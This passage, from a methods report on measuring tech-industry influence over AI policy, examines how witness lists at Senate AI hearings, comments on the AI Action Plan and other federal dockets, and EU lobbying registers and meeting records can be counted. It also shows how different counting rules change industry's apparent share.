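| Those labelled only "Tech Industry" | 8 | 38% |
| Also Margaret Mitchell, who worked at the AI startup Hugging Face | 9 | 43% |
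| Anyone with a past or present technology label | 13 | 62% |
| Also David Evan Harris, labelled as academia and formerly civil society | 14 | 67% |
| Also three witnesses from media companies and associations | 17 | 81% |

Harris appears in the table because the chair said that every witness at the sixth hearing had worked on AI for Meta, Google or OpenAI, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*. The official witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) gives Mitchell's former job at Google but omits her job at Hugging Face. A researcher should therefore check each witness's CV and not rely on one list.

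The text of Leach's study gives a different count, ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. The first five hearings had 17 witnesses, ten of them with a technology label, so this count may date from before Leach added the sixth hearing.

The broad rules also count some critics of the industry as part of it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whom Leach labels as both academia and technology industry, had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A former employee may also know a company's interests well and still argue against them.

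### What 21 witnesses can show

With 21 witnesses, reclassifying one person changes the industry's share by almost five percentage points. If the witnesses were a random sample of everyone who testifies on AI, the 95% confidence interval around the narrowest share, 38%, would run from 21% to 59%, a range that includes both a small minority and a clear majority. Reducing the margin of error to five points either way would take about 360 witnesses.

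The sample still supports one comparison, with the 17% business share that Ban and colleagues found among all congressional witnesses. Adding the three media witnesses to the eight from the technology industry gives 11 business witnesses, or 52%. The interval around that share starts at 32%, which is well above 17%, although Judiciary hearings may differ from the average.

One subcommittee chose all the witnesses under the same majority, so they were not a random sample. Three out of four witnesses at the hearing on election deepfakes were labelled only as technology industry, compared with none at the hearing on journalism. Excluding the journalism hearing raises the overall share of such witnesses from 38% to 47%, and excluding the deepfakes hearing lowers it to 29%. Adding more hearings by the same subcommittee would narrow the confidence interval, but the sample would still reflect the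 subcommittee's choices.

### Professors with company ties

In February 2024, Representative Ro Khanna invited 22 academics to a closed AI roundtable, saying he wanted objectivity instead of company leaders' views. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that 15 of them had ties to large technology companies. The report describes those ties, so readers can recount the academics using a narrower definition of a tie.

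| Ties that count | Academics | Share of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting for a company at the time | 1 | 5% |
| Any past or present job or consulting work | 5 | 23% |
| Also research or project funding from companies, or from executives' funds and charities | 8 | 36% |
| Also links to organisations with such funding | 15 | 68% |

The broadest rule includes West, whose institute launched with money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind but later stopped taking such funding and became a critic of the companies. The third row includes Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor who received $690,000 from Microsoft and told the Tech Transparency Project that the money came with no obligations.

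The rule for classifying witnesses as industry has a large effect on a small panel. Suppose a committee hears from an executive, a union leader, a civil rights lawyer and a professor with a Microsoft grant. Industry's share is 25% if only employees count and 50% if research funding also counts. It is best to record current employer, past employers and funding in separate columns so that readers can apply their own rule.

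Witnesses' positions need their own column, because people who don't work for a company can still make the industry's arguments. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* lists the witnesses at a September 2025 hearing on preemption as three fellows and a law professor, so a count by employer would put industry's share at zero. For the May 2025 House hearing, Tech Policy Press' *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing* includes a table of each witness's position on a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which is more useful than their job titles. An analysis should also specify whether it counts people or appearances, because some witnesses testify repeatedly. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes one think tank witness who testified at three House AI hearings within three months of 2025.

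### Speaking time and adopted language

Witnesses on the same panel can get very different amounts of attention, which a researcher can measure by splitting the transcript by speaker and counting words. If four witnesses speak 8,000 words and the only executive among them speaks 3,600, industry has 25% of the seats and 45% of the testimony. Opening statements and answers need separate counts, because House members choose whom to question and have five minutes for each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*. The count measures attention rather than approval, since an executive who faces hostile questions will also score highly.

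There may be few legislators present to hear the testimony. An attendance sheet from the House Oversight Committee (2025) lists six of a subcommittee's ten members as present at a 77-minute AI hearing.

It is harder to measure whether lawmakers adopt the industry's language. Leach found that industry witnesses and senators both assumed that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. Leach argues that these beliefs made strict regulation seem unrealistic or un-American. For example, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he did not think a pause in AI development would happen.

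Some evidence fits the idea that senators picked up industry claims. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal mentioned both among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat.

In other examples, the lawmaker spoke before the industry witness. Leach pairs a remark by William Dally of Nvidia that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a similar remark by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have taken the phrase from Dally's testimony. Some of the most optimistic claims came from outside industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the same letter as Bengio, estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Transcripts also cannot settle whether a shared belief is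 a misunderstanding, because that depends on evidence about the technology.

A stricter test would start with a distinctive phrase. At the first hearing, for example, IBM's Christina Montgomery used "precision regulation" to mean rules on particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The researcher would check whether senators or other witnesses had used the phrase before, which *CoCoHD* can help with, and then search for it in later speeches and bills. A common metaphor would work poorly because a senator could have heard it anywhere.

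*CoCoHD* includes a case study of energy hearings whose method can measure arguments that share no particular phrase. Hiray and colleagues labelled 1,000 sentences from these hearings by hand and trained a language model to classify the rest. Each hearing's score was the number of sentences favouring fossil fuels minus the number opposing them, divided by all relevant sentences. For AI, the labels could be support for and opposition to binding rules. An AI hearing with 200 relevant sentences, 70 supporting rules and 40 opposing them, would score +15%. Scoring witnesses and legislators separately would show whether legislators moved towards industry's position over several hearings. The team considered 1,000 labelled sentences too few to capture every attitude to energy, so an AI version would probably need more.

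### The closed AI Insight Forums

Much of the information from the Senate's AI Insight Forums was lost because there were no transcripts. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted the forums with three other senators. According to Fortune (2023), 165 guests attended nine sessions between September and December 2023, including technology executives, academics, venture capitalists and union representatives.

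VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* reported that the first session was closed to the press and public, and Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that other senators could not question the speakers. The guest list was public, so researchers could still measure access. The Daily Beast's *Chuck Schumer's AI Summit Is Already a Bust* counted 13 technology chief executives among 22 reported attendees, or 59%. Its examples include Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, who were no longer chief executives of Microsoft and Google. Counting only current chief executives would lower the share to 50% at most.

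Participants also submitted written statements, which Tech Policy Press collected (see the forum post *AI Insight Forum testimonies*). Researchers can code the positions in these statements as they would testimony. But the statements don't show which arguments senators took seriously or how participants replied to each other.

Public accounts of the discussion came from people in the room. After the second forum, Schumer told reporters that participants had called for at least $32 billion in government funding for AI research and related programmes, according to Axios' *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023). VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging* reported that the 21 attendees included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the head of the AI company Cohere and the AI safety advocate Max Tegmark. In that remark, Schumer did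 not say who proposed the figure or whether anyone objected, so a researcher who found the same figure in a later bill could not attribute it to industry.

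## Analysing comments on proposed AI rules

Anyone can comment on a proposed federal rule without an invitation, so comment dockets cover many more people and organisations than hearing records do. Organisations can also use comments to explain what they want and why, information that lobbying reports and state registers leave out.

### What a comment can show

The procedure, known as notice and comment, dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) traces it to a weakness in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which Congress created in 1935. The journal told citizens about official decisions but gave them no way to reply.

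Agencies also publish requests for information, which ask the public questions without proposing a rule. The White House issued one in February 2025 for its AI Action Plan. The final plan is advisory and does not have the force of law, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out.

Researchers can measure preference attainment more fully for a proposed rule than for a request for information, because only a proposed rule comes with a draft to use as a starting point. With a request for information, they can check whether the final document contains what a company wanted, but not how far it moved toward the company's position.

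A comment can set out a group's policy positions in detail, as a letter from AI Progress (2025) does. AI Progress is a 501(c)(4) organisation whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group asks the government to affirm that training AI models on publicly available works is fair use, an exception to copyright. It opposes a licensing system for training data because the system would have to handle royalties for billions of works. It also opposes laws that would make developers disclose their training data, arguing that foreign competitors would benefit. Its members' lobbyists may make different arguments in private.

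### From docket to dataset

To build a dataset of comments on AI dockets, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for eight terms, such as "frontier model", and selected 40 dockets at 10 agencies from the 208 results. They downloaded the comments and requested 146 unpublished ones under the Freedom of Information Act. This gave them 13,698 comments, most of which they did not analyse.

| Step | Comments |
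|---|---|
| Collected | 13,698 |
| Removed: under two pages, from individuals | 8,327 |
| Removed: under two pages, type of sender unknown | 2,125 |
| Removed: unreadable files, supplementary material and copies | 582 |
| Kept | 2,664 |

Tran and colleagues excluded comments shorter than two pages because earlier research had found that they rarely contain much substance. This rule alone removed 76% of the comments. The comments they kept appear to come from only 26 of the 40 dockets, since one of their statistical models lists 26.

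Form letters need a separate rule. Tran and colleagues compared every pair of comments in a docket and treated two as near-copies if their text was more than 90% the same. One such pair came from an artist and the owner of a small animation business, whose letters differ little except in how they describe themselves. A study of evidence can reasonably drop copies because they add no evidence, but a study of campaigning should keep one copy and record how many people sent it.

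NITRD, the federal office that published the AI Action Plan comments, first removed duplicate and non-responsive submissions, according to its *Comments Received in Response to*. Researchers therefore may not be able to use the public file to measure the full size of any letter-writing campaign.

Next, Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract citations and authors' details from the text. Four people labelled the same small sample to see how well humans agreed. Their agreement on locating citations was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then labelled 4,813 passages in another 101 comments by hand and compared the model's output with those labels. In the results below, precision is the share of the model's extractions that were right, and recall is the share of the correct items that the model found.

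| Item extracted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a citation | 82% | 90% |
| Link | 80% | 82% |
| Footnote or reference | 81% | 81% |
| Author's name | 89% | 88% |
| Author's affiliation | 76% | 65% |

The model did worst on affiliations, which any measure of industry's share depends on. This mattered less because the team needed the model's answer only where the official metadata lacked a name or affiliation. A separate automated step assigned each organisation an official industry code, with 84% accuracy on a test set of 100.

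Some comments are hard to attribute by any method. The government's file name for AI Progress's letter begins with "Avoq", a name that does not appear in the letter, so a coder who relied on file names would not discover that eight AI companies were behind it.

Even a coder who knew the members of AI Progress would have to decide which group its letter belongs to. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, put all non-profits and trade associations under "civil society", so they moved one comment, from a non-profit made up of technology companies, out of their "Big Tech" category. AI Progress would count as civil society under the same rule, although six of its eight members are on the study's list of Big Tech companies.

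The last steps are to code each comment's content and check the codes against human judgement. Tran and colleagues coded evidence but not positions. Carvão and colleagues used a language model to assign each AI Action Plan comment up to two of six "worldviews", such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". To test the approach, they compared two models, which agreed on about 99% of institution types and about 85% of worldviews. They then corrected a few errors by hand.

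Agreement between models is a weaker test than agreement with human labels, because both models can make the same mistake. Civil society made up 97% of the comments that Carvão and colleagues kept, so two models could agree on 99% of them and still be poor at identifying companies. A 1% disagreement rate across 9,583 comments is about 96 comments, more than a third of the 265 that came from technology companies.

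Coding by tone or keyword can also miss what a company asked for. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that the word "safety" appears once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and never in Meta's. Anthropic used it only to refer to the government's AI Safety Institute. But Carvão and colleagues report that Anthropic wanted to require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. A search for "safety" would not find that request. Recording each request in its own row, as with positions on state bills, avoids the problem.

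### Who cites the most evidence

Tran and colleagues wanted to know which commenters give regulators the most evidence. They analysed citation counts with negative binomial regression, a standard method for data with many low numbers and a few high ones. The model estimates how many times more citations one type of commenter includes than another in comments of equal length. It also allows for some organisations and dockets having more citations in general, so ten heavily referenced comments from one university do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

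Each ratio compares a group with businesses. The last column below multiplies the ratio by 4.0, the number of citations the model predicts for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | Baseline | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
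| Government | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |

The gap between businesses and the groups below them in the table is clear, but the differences among those four groups are not statistically significant. By the model's estimate, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, which is as large as the difference between a business and a university.

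The groups also cited different types of source. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the business rate and government documents at 2.3 times. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies make informal arguments and their associations make legal ones. If so, a researcher who counted trade associations as industry would find a smaller gap between industry and everyone else.

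The team also measured how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% did so at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The differences between types of commenter were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so heavy self-citation seems to be a habit of particular organisations.

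Businesses may cite themselves more than the data show, because the records that identify authors' employers are more complete for research articles than for websites, and businesses rely heavily on websites. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

### Whether companies overwhelm regulators with information

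The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for when well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information. Tran and colleagues find that businesses cite less than most other organisations, so they see little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture.

The study's design makes this kind of capture hard to detect. Wagner's theory is about volume, but the model compares comments of equal length. If businesses write longer comments, they could still supply more information in total. By the model's estimates, a business comment twice as long as a university's would have about as many citations. The team also removed every attachment after the first from the 165 submissions that had several. Many were duplicates, but others were research papers and reports, the kind of material that could overwhelm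 an agency.

Citation counts are also a poor measure of a company's information advantage, because they miss information given without a source. For example, a developer may describe its own unpublished test results, which nobody else could have given the agency.

Citations also do not measure influence. An agency could adopt an unsourced sentence from a large company and ignore a university letter with 60 references. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the citations affected regulators, and many of the dockets have not led to regulation. Determining whether agencies change rules in response to comments requires a different test.

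The choice of dockets could also hide influence. The study includes only dockets that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. If companies persuaded an agency to abandon a rule, the docket would probably not be in the data. Tran and colleagues left out 168 search results. Many of these may have had little to do with AI, but it would be useful to check the rest for abandoned proposals.

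Tran and colleagues also interpret civil society groups as "honest brokers", who keep a range of policy options open, because they cite many types of source. But the data do not record which options a comment supports, and an advocacy group can cite research, laws and news articles in support of a single demand. The study is good evidence against the claim that companies cite more references in AI dockets than anyone else. It is much weaker evidence about capture through other information or other channels, so the word "alone" in its conclusion is important.

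### Who answered the AI Action Plan request

The largest AI docket is for the AI Action Plan, which received comments until March 15, 2025. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) presents the volume as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI. Three analyses divided the 10,068 published comments differently.

| Analysis | Breakdown |
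|---|---|
| IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) | 9,313 individuals and 721 organisations |
| Carvão and colleagues | 16 from Big Tech, 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, 9,318 from civil society, and 485 discarded |
| IAPP | 755 organisations and more than 9,000 individuals |

The figures 9,313 and 9,318 are nearly identical but count different things. IFP, a think tank, counted individuals. Carvão and colleagues' civil society category combines individuals, such as an anonymous illustrator, with universities, trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce, and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo.

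According to IFP, about 95% of the individual submissions concerned AI and copyright, and many focused on the effects on artists. IFP describes more than 90% of them as extremely short, negative and without substance. Carvão and colleagues discarded only 5% of all comments for being off-topic, unserious or too vague. A two-sentence letter from an illustrator who opposes unpaid training on their work has a clear position but no policy detail, so either judgement is reasonable.

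How dominant industry looks depends on whether comments from individuals are counted. In 2024, for example, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on AI models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Aaronson and Moreno counted 326 commenters, of whom 241 were individuals, 30 were firms and 9 were business or trade associations.

| Comments | Who counts as industry | Share of all comments | Share after filtering |
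|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 open-weights request | Firms and trade associations | 12% (39 of 326) | 46% (39 of 85), without individuals |
| 2025 AI Action Plan request | Technology companies and venture capital firms | 2.6% (265 of 10,068) | About 37% (265 of 721), without individuals |
| Tran and colleagues' dockets | Businesses | At least 5% (709 of 13,698) | 27% (709 of 2,664), without short comments and other exclusions |

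The AI Action Plan row combines Carvão and colleagues' count of companies with IFP's count of organisations, so its filtered share is approximate. The share would be higher if it included trade associations and companies in other sectors. The 5% for Tran and colleagues is a minimum because some of the comments they removed may have come from businesses. The last two rows probably overlap, since Tran and colleagues also downloaded comments from NITRD.

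A report could truthfully give industry's share of comments on the same docket as 2.6% (unfiltered), which plays down its role, or 37% (filtered), which emphasises it. The filtered share better measures industry's weight among organised interests. The unfiltered share mostly reflects how many individuals a campaign or news story prompted to write, and it does not measure public opinion either, because the commenters chose to take part.

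### What companies asked for

Until the government published the comments in April 2025, the public could read only those that submitters had released themselves. In March, Meyer (2025) compared the submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, whose requests differed, but could not include Meta's because the company had not released it.

Companies took different positions on export controls. Google wanted "balanced" controls, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Anthropic wanted stricter controls on chips and restrictions on exporting some model weights, while Meta opposed export controls on open weights, as Carvão and colleagues report. The Center for Data Innovation criticised export controls as often reactive, while Anthropic and the think tank CNAS called for new agreements between governments to stop chip smuggling, according to Just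 Security.

Preemption drew more agreement, with Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz all supporting it in some form. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed instead to state legislatures' work on fairness. IFP found that the developers of the most advanced models concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided civil rights and evidence of risks. Advocacy organisations concentrated on ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property.

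*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares the subjects of submissions from academics, individuals and the private sector with those of the final plan. It uses topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's impact on life, and other groups wrote more about its development. Karakanta and colleagues conclude that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development.

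Topic models cannot show which side the plan took on an issue. Anthropic and Meta both wrote about export controls, so both comments would match a plan that covered the subject, whatever it recommended. Comparing topics also favoured the private sector. The executive order that commissioned the plan had already set the goals of American dominance in AI and fewer burdens on private companies, and NITRD asked for actions that would serve those goals. A company's direct answer would resemble the plan more closely than an artist's comment about lost work, even if the White House read neither.

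### How the requests compare with the final plan

Comparing individual requests with the plan's text is more informative than comparing topics. The table uses IAPP's analysis and the copy of the plan in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

| Request | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for energy and data centres | Amazon, Anthropic | Included |
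| Support for open models | IBM, Meta | Included |
| Preemption of state AI laws | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Partly: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds |
| Compulsory testing of models that pose security risks | Anthropic | Partly: government evaluations, but no duty on developers |
| Confirmation that AI training is fair use | AI Progress | Absent |
| Bias audits and documentation of AI decisions | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Absent |

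The first five rows are company requests. The plan included two, partly included two and omitted one, so the companies got 40% of what they asked for if partial results count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. A different selection of requests would give different percentages. A full study would have to list every request in each submission before looking at the plan, because a researcher who starts from the plan will notice the requests that succeeded and may miss those that failed.

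Coding a topic as "absent" can also hide a favourable result. AI Progress wanted the government to confirm fair use, but also to preserve existing copyright law and reject a new licensing system. The plan left copyright alone, which met the second request. IAPP notes that President Trump, announcing the plan, warned against enforcing copyright so strictly that it would inhibit innovation. By IAPP's count, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individual commenters had raised copyright, and the plan gave them nothing on it.

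Companies have their own reasons for describing the plan as a success. In a post on the day the White House released it, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, including those on energy permits and federal use of AI. It also listed what it still wanted, such as transparency rules for developers and continued controls on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Such a post helps identify which requests mattered to a company, but it cannot establish that the company's comment led to any of the recommendations.

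Some of the plan's priorities clearly did not come from the comments. IAPP found that only a few organisations had shown much interest in "woke AI", which the administration made a top priority. The plan also went further than the comments did on chip manufacturing and military involvement in AI. Since the administration added ideas of its own, it may also have reached some of the industry's positions independently.

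The plan does not identify where its ideas came from. AI Progress's letter ends with a statement that the government may reuse its contents in the plan without attribution. To trace a passage, a researcher would have to search for its distinctive phrases in all 10,068 submissions and the administration's earlier statements, as with hearing transcripts.

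## Measuring AI lobbying in the European Union

The EU publishes more about lobbyists' meetings than the United States does, but less about their spending. A company declares its EU lobbying costs once a year as a single range covering all subjects, so the figure does not show how much it spent on the AI Act. The Commission and the Parliament publish lists of meetings that give the organisation, date and subject, and the Commission also uses consultations to ask organisations what they want.

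### What organisations declare in the Transparency Register

The Commission, the Parliament and the Council share the Transparency Register. No law requires organisations to join it, but they must register before they can meet a commissioner or hold an access pass to the Parliament. Governments of countries outside the EU are exempt (Suresh, Radojevic et al., 2023, *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*). If American officials complain about the AI Act at a company's request, the register does not record it.

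The register has more than 17,500 entries, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a report by the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory. Over 8,250 are companies and trade associations, and fewer than 4,750 are non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

Each organisation describes its goals, the EU laws and policies it follows, the associations it belongs to, and the number of its lobbying staff in full-time equivalents. An organisation that lists the AI Act reveals its interest in the law but not its position. The financial information it reports depends on the type of organisation.

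| Type of organisation | What it declares |
|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | Annual EU lobbying costs, as a range |
| Non-commercial organisations, such as NGOs and think tanks | Total budget and main funders, but no lobbying costs |
| Lobbying consultancies and law firms | Income from each client for lobbying |

This split, which dates from September 2021, rules out a direct comparison between industry and civil society spending. A charity that spends 4% of its €5 million total budget on EU lobbying spends €200,000. It would appear to spend more than five times as much as a company that declares €900,000, although it spends less than a quarter as much.

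Organisations must update their entries at least once a year, but on no fixed date, so a single download mixes financial years. The official register doesn't keep old entries, but researchers can find them in LobbyFacts, a database in which the two campaign groups have saved the register's data every day since 2012.

### Meetings on and off the public lists

The Commission publishes lobbyists' meetings with commissioners, their political advisers and managers. In January 2025, new rules extended the managers covered from directors-general down to heads of unit, so a rise in published meetings between 2024 and 2025 may come partly from this change.

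Counting only the meetings of commissioners' advisers avoids this problem. LobbyControl cites such a count by the news service Table.Media, which found more meetings with companies in 2025 than in any year since records began in 2014. Companies had 40% of the advisers' meetings, business associations 29% and NGOs 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission. These figures cover every policy area, not just AI.

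The Parliament at first required only members in key positions, such as the rapporteurs who steer a bill through committee, to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Since November 2023, all members have had to publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists about parliamentary business.

These lists omit some contact with the Commission. Commission officials hold workshops called "reality checks", where they ask mainly companies how EU rules work in practice and where the rules could be cut. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* reports that these workshops are exempt from the Commission's standard transparency rules. In October 2025 Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory had to file an access request to learn which organisations had attended five reality checks on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Commission extended its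 deadline for answering to November 27, eight days after it expected to publish the proposal, but eventually released documents.

The biggest gap is at the Council. Its participation in the register covers senior officials of its own secretariat, but not the national ministers and diplomats who negotiate the law. Each member state's rules determine whether its ministers' and diplomats' meetings become public.

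*Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), a LobbyControl article, describes an email that Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries sent to a Danish official in March 2026. He wrote that he had heard the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's omnibus proposals, and asked for a conversation. The email was not published until October, after the Council had agreed its position. Denmark has one of 27 votes in the Council, so similar contacts may have taken place in many other capitals.

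National sources provide some of the missing information. Germany's lobby register publishes papers that companies send to the federal government, including one from Google in August 2025 on EU data protection law. Ireland published the submissions it received before taking over the Council's rotating presidency in July 2026, including Meta's.

### Linking an entry to its meetings and submissions

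To follow one company through these records, a researcher can start with its register entry and save a dated copy. The entry's identification number is more useful than the name, which can differ from the one the public knows. Meta's entry is under "Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries", and Google's is also under an Irish company.

The researcher then lists the associations and consultancies that may speak for the company. Consultancies have to name their clients, so the researcher can compare their entries with the company's. For example, LobbyControl found that the food company Danone declared payments to a consultancy whose own entry did not mention Danone.

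The researcher then searches the Commission's and the Parliament's meeting lists for the number and every version of the name. Suresh and colleagues used software that tolerates small spelling differences to match names in members' meeting lists to register entries, and found 1,365 links between 125 members and 565 organisations. Such matches need a manual check, especially for short names and acronyms.

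Consultation submissions are on the Commission's "Have Your Say" website, where organisations can give their register number. The researcher should download any attached position paper as well as the form text, because the detailed requests are usually in the attachment. Papers obtained from national sources and through access requests go into the same file.

The resulting table has one row for each contact, giving the date, the institution, the subject, the organisations present and any position they took on a specific provision. Most rows from meeting lists will have no position, so the researcher has to look for one in a submission from about the same time.

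### What the digital industry declares

The best-known figure for the digital industry's spending on lobbying the EU is €151 million a year. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) attributes it to an October 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which put the total at €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* gives €131 million for 2023, which must be a misprint, because the 33.6% increase it reports matches only €113 million.

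The two groups reached the total by adding up the lowest value of each company's range, except for the bottom range, up to €10,000, for which they used €5,000, as *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* explains. They also counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the Parliament. Both numbers cover all the industry's EU lobbying, including on competition, privacy and telecoms policy, with no separate figure for AI.

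Ten companies and associations accounted for €49 million of the total, up from €40 million two years earlier, according to Euronews (2025). The total grew by €38 million over the same period, so about three-quarters of the growth came from the rest of the industry, either because smaller lobbies declared more or because new ones joined the register.

Using the lowest value of each range makes the total conservative, but it can exaggerate or hide changes. A company whose costs rise from €199,000 to €201,000 moves from the €100,000–€199,999 range to the next one, so its contribution to the total doubles. Meta already declares the highest range, €10 million or more, so any further increase in its costs would not change the total.

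The 2026 league table has a different scope. It covers only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million, and its data are from May 2026.

| Total | Who it covers | Published |
|---|---|---|
| €151 million | The whole digital industry | October 2025 |
| €49 million | The ten biggest spenders in the digital industry | October 2025 |
| €73 million | The 23 technology companies and associations that declare €1 million or more | June 2026 |

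Several of the largest companies declared more in 2026, so the difference between the first and last rows does not mean that spending halved. Amazon's figure rose by €2 million in a year to €9 million, and Apple's by €1 million to €8 million. Technology had the highest total of any sector in the league table, ahead of finance at €66.75 million.

The league table's growth rates are probably too high. LobbyControl took the 173 companies and associations, from all sectors, that declared at least €1 million in 2026 and looked up what they had declared in 2020. Their combined total rose by 49%. This selection favours organisations that increased their spending, because one that cut its spending from €3 million to €900,000 in that period is left out of both years' totals. A fairer test would also follow the organisations that declared at least €1 million in 2020.

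False declarations are another problem. Before calculating its total, LobbyControl removed 16 of 189 entries because their lobbying costs seemed implausibly high. It believes that under-reporting is significant and that its total is probably too low. After a complaint by the two groups in 2025, however, the register's staff secured corrections worth €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million were increases and the rest were reductions and deleted entries. These corrections do not support the idea that errors in the register mostly hide spending, although exaggerated figures may be easier to spot, since an unknown company with no Brussels office stands out when it declares millions.

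The total may also count membership fees twice, as in the US reports, because LobbyControl left out consultancies and law firms but kept trade associations.

### Counting meetings

*Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) reports that representatives of the largest technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament in the first half of 2025. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) puts the average at three meetings a day, which is correct if only working days are counted, and reports that AI was the most lobbied topic.

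*Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports a Financial Times analysis that compared the register with the meeting lists. It found 302 meetings for Google and its subsidiaries since the 2024 European election, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon. No European company had as many. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) treats the analysis as evidence that American companies have more influence than European ones, but meetings measure access rather than influence, and these covered all subjects, not only AI.

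Comparing companies individually also understates how well European business can organise. Stan (2026), in *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen*, reports that the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens have formed a group that wants the EU to cut rules faster. A meeting between that group and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen could count as one meeting or seven, one for each company.

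Industry's share depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Suppose a commissioner's office holds five meetings on AI law in a month.

| Meeting | Organisations present | People attending for them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud company | 4 |
| 2 | Cloud company | 3 |
| 3 | Model developer | 2 |
| 4 | Consumer group | 1 |
| 5 | Cloud company, trade association, consumer group, digital rights group, trade union | 5, one from each |

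The cloud company, the model developer and the trade association are industry, and the other three organisations are not.

| Unit | Industry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Different organisations | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Meetings with industry alone | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| People attending | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| Meetings with any industry representative | 4 of 5 | 80% |

Counting organisations shows how many different interests the office heard from, but it includes the cloud company only once despite its three meetings. Counting people mostly measures how many staff an organisation can send, and the four people from the cloud company in the first meeting presumably made the same argument. Meetings are the best measure of officials' time. Counting the roundtable as two-fifths industry would put industry's share of meetings at 3.4 of 5, or 68%.

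Real data can be just as concentrated. Of the 146 Commission meetings in the first half of 2025, Amazon had 43 and Apple 29, according to AppleInsider. If none of these were joint meetings, the two companies had 49% of the meetings.

The attendance figures for the five reality checks on the Digital Omnibus are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether they count organisations or people. LobbyControl reports 138 attendees, of which 114 were companies and 9 were civil society organisations. If each attendee stands for one organisation, companies made up 83% of the total, or 93% if the 15 attendees that were neither are excluded. If the 138 were people, and some companies sent several, neither percentage is reliable. Either way, companies greatly outnumbered civil society organisations. In the Commission's implementation dialogues, another type of meeting about simplifying EU rules, The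 Good Lobby puts business at 71.1% of participants and civil society at 11.3%.

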